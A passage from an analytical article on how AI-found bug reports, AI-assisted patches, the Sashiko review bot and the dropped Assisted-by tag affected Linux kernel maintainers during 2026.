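The private list made this worse. If five people run the same model over the same driver, they may all find the same use-after-free. Because they can't see each other's reports on a private list, all five send one, and someone on the security team has to work out that they describe the same bug. The secrecy also achieves little, since an attacker can run the same model. Torvalds called bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret".

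He asked people using AI to read the documentation, write a patch as well, and "add some real value on *top* of what the AI did". He didn't ask them to stop using AI, but he didn't want random reports from people who didn't understand them.

Sashiko had been public for two months by then, but neither Torvalds's message nor the GamingOnLinux article mentioned it. Sharwood (2026), in *Linux security mailing list 'almost unmanageable'*, blamed "AI-powered bug hunters", and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* blamed researchers running the same AI tools against the same code. Both descriptions fit Torvalds's message but not Sashiko, which reads patches from public archives and replies to them in public. Someone could report a Sashiko finding to the security list, but there is no sign that such reports were a large share of the total.

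### What reporters now have to do

Torvalds was drawing attention to rules that already existed. Tarreau had turned recent discussions on the security list into a set of patches (*Documentation*, 2026), which Corbet accepted on 12 May. The patches covered which bugs don't need private handling, when not to copy the security list, and the minimum standard for AI-assisted reports. Corbet told Torvalds in his request (*Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*) that he wanted to get the text out quickly, "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

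The central rule, in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, is that someone who found a bug with AI "must treat it as public", because the security team keeps seeing several researchers report the same bug, often on the same day. The reporter should still keep the reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the bug, off the public list, mentioning only that they have one and sending it privately if a maintainer asks.

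Reporters must also start with a short summary in plain text and avoid inventing dramatic consequences. They need to test the reproducer, and if the tool can't produce one that works, they should seriously doubt the report. They should also test a fix before sending anything, and judge what is worth reporting. For example, if nobody has touched a file for over a year and one person maintains it, the code probably has almost no users left.

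Linux kernel documentation's *Coding assistants*, as it stood in September, was even stricter with AI assistants, requiring them to write a fix for any bug they found on the grounds that "an AI assistant able to find a bug is able to fix it", with very rare exceptions. The assistant should write the fix in the same session, while its earlier reasoning is still part of its input. It must then check that the fix works and, if it doesn't, discard it and try another.

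This moves work from the security team to the reporter, which seems fair. But it also turns many bug reports into patches that somebody has to review. A GamingOnLinux reader, tuubi, expected most of these reporters to have their LLM produce a patch and send it without understanding the problem or the code. If tuubi is right, the rules relieve the security list partly by moving work to reviewers such as Stoakes.

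Sashiko's findings wouldn't meet this standard because they come without a reproducer or a tested fix. That is reasonable for a bug in the patch under review, since the author is already working on the code and can correct it in the next version. It is harder to justify for a pre-existing bug. A person who sent a maintainer an untested, AI-written report of an old use-after-free would be breaking the rules, but Sashiko can include much the same report in its review of a two-line fix.

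### How the security team coped

Kroah-Hartman's slides, which he labelled as personal opinion, list four changes. The team had started documenting the kernel's threat model, which describes the attacks the kernel is supposed to withstand. It now required reporters to copy the maintainers of the affected code on their reports, and asked reporters for an initial patch. It had also found funding for a full-time developer to help with the security list.

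The threat model matters because, according to the documentation, most reports to the security team are about ordinary bugs. For example, a program that already has full control of a machine can usually crash it in many ways, so one more way isn't a vulnerability. Without this information, an LLM may write several pages about the danger of such a crash.

The slides also explain why the flood is unlikely to stop soon. In their case study, an unnamed "someone" pointed LLMs at 200 targets, ran 11 sessions at once for three days, and spent $10,000 on tokens. This produced 108 verified critical findings, at about $93 each. The slides don't identify the targets, and one anonymous case is weak evidence about typical costs. Still, if a maintainer needs even half a day to understand, fix and test each critical bug, all 108 would take 54 working days, compared with the three days it took to find them.

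Kroah-Hartman wrote that even the "best" models were still wrong a quarter of the time. He wrote this just after a slide about asking a model to fix code, so the figure may be about fixes more than reports, and it doesn't measure Sashiko's accuracy. He also complained that LLMs write overlong commit messages and too many code comments. On the last slide, he predicted "a rough 18 months".

Ignoring the reports is risky, though. According to his slides, the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2024. The 2026 figure is minus seven days, which presumably means that attacks began, on average, a week before disclosure. These figures appear to cover software in general rather than Linux.

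One way to reduce the number of reports is to delete the code they are about. On 27 November, Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to remove a driver called `vme_user`. In the request, which OpenNET reproduces, he said that nobody used the driver any more but LLMs were "falling all over themselves" to find security bugs in it. Deleting the driver takes less time than answering the reports and, if he is right that it has no users, harms nobody.

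### Who answers for an AI-written patch?

The argument about AI-written patches started well before Sashiko. In the same June 2025 talk where someone asked about reviewing patches with LLMs, Sasha Levin revealed that an LLM had written one of his patches, which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*).

Some developers wanted to settle first whether the kernel should accept such patches at all. Stoakes asked for an official policy. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their own code and would paste his review questions back into the tool that wrote it. He thought maintainers couldn't complain about overload while encouraging people to send more such patches. Mark Brown expected people to use LLMs regardless of the rules, and saw some value in encouraging them to be open about it. Kees Cook,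 a security developer, thought a ban would be impossible to enforce.

The maintainers reached a rough consensus at their December 2025 summit. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) gives the main points: a human must be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions aren't welcome, and authors should disclose the tools they used. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it. The resulting document came out with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

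The kernel holds developers accountable through the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies their right to submit the code. An AI tool may not add this line. Under Levin's draft in *README*, the human who submits AI-assisted code is responsible for that certification. Other developers wanted the line to cover more than legal rights. Steve Rostedt proposed documenting that it also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it, and the filesystem developer Al Viro said somebody must be able to answer questions about any patch.

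Maintainers had spent years dealing with people who clearly didn't understand their own patches, and Corbet doubted that a document telling contributors to understand their tools' output would slow such people down. The rule does give a maintainer a reason to stop reading when an author can't answer a basic question, but the maintainer still has to read enough of the patch to ask one.

### The Assisted-by tag

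Under the April rules, a developer who used an AI tool added a line naming the tool and the model version, such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`, followed by any specialised analysis tools. The patch *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* soon added a warning to the general instructions for contributors that authors who didn't acknowledge an advanced coding tool might find it harder to get their work accepted.

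Supporters of disclosure thought the tag would let developers search the history for every patch a tool had helped write if that tool turned out to introduce a certain kind of bug. Laurent Pinchart thought a formal tag would help in the same way with copyright problems. Reviewers could also use the tag to see that an AI tool had helped write a patch before they spent an hour on it.

Kicinski argued in 2025 that the information was relevant only during review, so recording it permanently would just advertise the tools. On 1 July 2026, Brauner made a similar complaint in *coding-assistants* and proposed shortening the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Stoakes and others approved the change. Corbet replied to Brauner that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter form would end this.

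Within days, another patch proposed dropping the requirement because the data was "flawed at best" and nobody had clearly explained why the kernel was collecting it. Kroah-Hartman objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He said the tag was meant to show whether someone had used an LLM and was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. As a compromise, Pinchart suggested a tag followed by a few words on what the LLM did, such as "generate some test cases". He thought most people in the thread cared more about how an author had used AI than about which model it was.

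That would have been more informative. "Assisted-by: LLM" looks the same whether the model corrected the grammar of a commit message or wrote a whole driver. It was also unclear how much help required a tag. Rostedt had suggested in 2025 that authors disclose any algorithm an AI creates for them. By that test, an author would need a tag for pasting in a new locking scheme from an LLM, but not for fixing a memory leak that Sashiko reported.

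People made little use of the data. In September, for example, Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for the unusual size of the test release Linux 7.3-rc2. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the tag could have shown whether AI was responsible, but nobody had checked. A count would have given only a minimum, though, because many contributors left the tag out and at least one maintainer stripped it from patches.

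### Dropping the tag

The maintainers decided in October to remove the requirement. The patch Posch linked to, dated 9 October, came from the email address of Levin, who had drafted the original rules. Posch thought the patch seemed certain to go through.

Maintainers still want to know how an author created a patch, according to LWN's account, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post very critical of the decision. They agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the email that introduces a patch series, and not in the permanent history. Konstantin Ryabitsev had argued for the same approach in August 2025. Some headlines overstated the decision. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), for example, quoted a report that people no longer had to declare their use of LLMs.

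LPAR first objects that when somebody finds a terrible bug, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM wrote the code. This is a real loss, but smaller than it sounds, because so many authors had left the tag out. The mailing-list archives will still contain the cover letters, so anyone can check a single commit by looking up its thread. Counting AI-assisted commits across a whole release, however, will take much longer than searching the history for a tag.

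The second objection is about copyright. In the United States, people can't claim copyright on AI-generated output, and someone registering a partly AI-generated work has to say which parts are human-made. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel are human-made, companies could ignore the GPL, but admits that the courts haven't settled this. The tag wouldn't have solved the problem, because it applied to a whole commit and didn't identify which lines an LLM had written. The kernel also contains decades of code from before LLMs, which a company would have to replace before it could avoid the GPL.

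For a maintainer, the cover letter is arguably a better place than the tag to disclose LLM use, because an author can explain there what the LLM did and how they checked it. This still depends on authors being honest, as the tag did.

### Torvalds's own patches

On 10 October, the day after Levin's patch, Torvalds published eight experimental patches he had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They change how the kernel reads the page cache, the copies of file data it keeps in memory (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup*, 2026).

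When the kernel reads a cached page, it normally adds one to a counter so that nothing can free the page during the read, then subtracts one afterwards. When many threads read the same file, they have to wait for each other to update the same counter. The experimental patches use RCU to do some of these reads without updating the counter.

In Torvalds's test, eight threads repeatedly read 16 bytes from one file, and the patches raised the speed from about 10 million reads a second to between 30 and 33 million. With a single thread, which doesn't have to wait for others, the speed rose only from about 8 million to nearly 9 million. He ran the tests on his laptop with some security protections switched off, so ordinary programs are unlikely to get a threefold gain. The patches also make some reads slower and delay the reuse of memory.

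He wrote that the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the commit message "were done with an LLM coding assistant (Claude Code) under my direction". The message also lists unresolved problems at length. This gives far more information than a tag would have and is close to what Pinchart had asked for. As of 12 October, Torvalds had not merged the patches.

This is AI-assisted work under nearly ideal conditions. Torvalds can judge the design himself, and he uses a lot of computing for checking. He ends each session with a clean-up pass of a couple of hours that, among other things, makes sure the comments match the code, according to LWN's account as quoted by LPAR. A newcomer with a free LLM account lacks both the experience and the tokens to do this. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* describes a similar divide. Most of the new LLM-assisted patches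 came from people the community didn't know, but two large sets from respected developers were received rather differently.

### AI fixes become routine

Torvalds's release announcements show his view changing over the year. When he released Linux 7.0 in April, he suspected that AI tools would keep finding corner cases for a while, and that this might be the "new normal". He was less happy by the fifth release candidate of 7.1, a stage when developers are supposed to send only important fixes. In a message quoted by Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks kernel regressions, Torvalds called many of the fixes "simply so irrelevant" that they should have waited, and he planned to be stricter.

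In August, the last test versions of Linux 7.2 were still growing when they should have been shrinking. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that Torvalds attributed this to reviews by various AI tools, while people still wrote and submitted the patches. "Reviews" could mean checking new patches or searching existing kernel code. Sashiko mainly checks patches for bugs before they go in, which should make late fixes less common. Late fixes mostly come from people who use AI to search existing code, though some come from old bugs that Sashiko finds.

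When Torvalds released Linux 7.4-rc2 on 8 November, he wrote that AI fixes had again driven much of the work. He said he would stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted", according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). He didn't name the tools or say which patches he meant. The size of the release doesn't show AI's share, because it also included code he had been too busy to merge into the first release candidate, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) notes.

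In the same message, Torvalds said Alexei Starovoitov had told him that BPF developers were now fixing bugs faster than people reported new ones. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't got that far, but that the tide might be "starting to turn".

BPF may have fewer bugs left for people to find because it is a much smaller body of code than networking, without hundreds of drivers for old hardware. BPF was also an early user of Mason's review prompts, but AI review alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Networking also had AI review on every patch before Sashiko's launch, and in August its maintainers described themselves as overwhelmed.

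### Why Stoakes stopped reviewing

Three days after Torvalds's message, Tom's Hardware reported that Stoakes was stepping back from memory management and, in its headline, blamed the volume of submissions and a shortage of reviewers. Stoakes complained about the time wasted on AI slop, which he said was now "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", and warned that "we're only at the start of this".

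In these remarks, Stoakes gives the patches that people submit as the reason and doesn't mention Sashiko. His "half" is a different figure from his estimate in March that about half of Sashiko's comments were valid. He had found those comments tiring and opposed Morton's rule, so Sashiko may have added to the strain, but he had also welcomed the tool.

Stoakes and Torvalds could both have been right in November, because they see different patches. Stoakes was reading submissions before anyone had rejected the bad ones. Torvalds gets the patches that maintainers have already accepted, so for him AI mostly means many small, correct fixes, and the situation looks better to him the more slop reviewers reject.

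### Does Sashiko lighten the load?

Sashiko saves reviewers the most time when a patch's author runs it before posting, because reviewers then get a better first version and have no findings to read. It is less certain to save time when it reviews a patch on a public list, because a maintainer may have to read both the patch and the review.

As an invented example, suppose a maintainer needs an hour to read each version of a series, and Sashiko raises four findings that each take the maintainer five minutes, or 20 minutes per series. Sashiko would have to save the maintainer one full reading in every three series to make up for that time, not counting time saved later because fewer bugs reach the kernel. A maintainer who can leave the findings to the patch authors, as KVM's usually can, would make up the time with far fewer saved readings.

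Sashiko is less useful against the kind of patch that drove Stoakes away. A patch may have no bugs and still be pointless, or fix a problem that can't occur. Sashiko looks for flaws in a patch's design, but none of its eleven stages is meant to decide whether the kernel needs the change. It could well find no problems in a useless LLM-written clean-up, and a person would still have to read and reject it.

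Sashiko may even encourage some of these authors. In 2025, Hildenbrand worried about contributors who pass his questions to an LLM and send back the answer. With Sashiko, they can do this without a human reviewer. The bot reports a problem, the author's LLM rewrites the patch, and everyone on the mailing list gets another version that its author may not understand.

On the other hand, a serious finding gives a busy maintainer a good reason to leave a patch until its author has responded. This is a kind of screening before humans read the patch, and it takes the maintainer almost no effort. The July dispute over triage began with a plan that could make this screening easier. According to *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* (2026), a news post on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, developers were discussing whether to connect Sashiko to Patchwork, which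 many maintainers use to track patches. Maintainers could then see which patches had findings without searching a separate website.

There is little data on whether any of this saves time. Gushchin and Morton counted how often findings were right or led to changes, but not how long people spent on them. Kicinski's networking figures come closest to measuring workload, and they show that the average series needed more versions in the first cycle with full AI review than before. But that result covers a single cycle, before the networking developers adopted Sashiko. Those developers were overwhelmed in August, but that doesn't prove AI review failed, because submissions were growing and the load might have been worse without it.

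Subsystems turned on Sashiko's emails at different times. KVM began on 22 May, for example, and the flash memory list some weeks later. Researchers could estimate the effect of the emails by using the public archives to compare the number of versions per series, the number of human replies and the time until merging before and after each list made the change, with lists that never did as a control. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because maintainers who choose Sashiko may differ from those who don't. Researchers would also have to read cover letters to separate AI-written patches from the rest, now that the tag is being removed.
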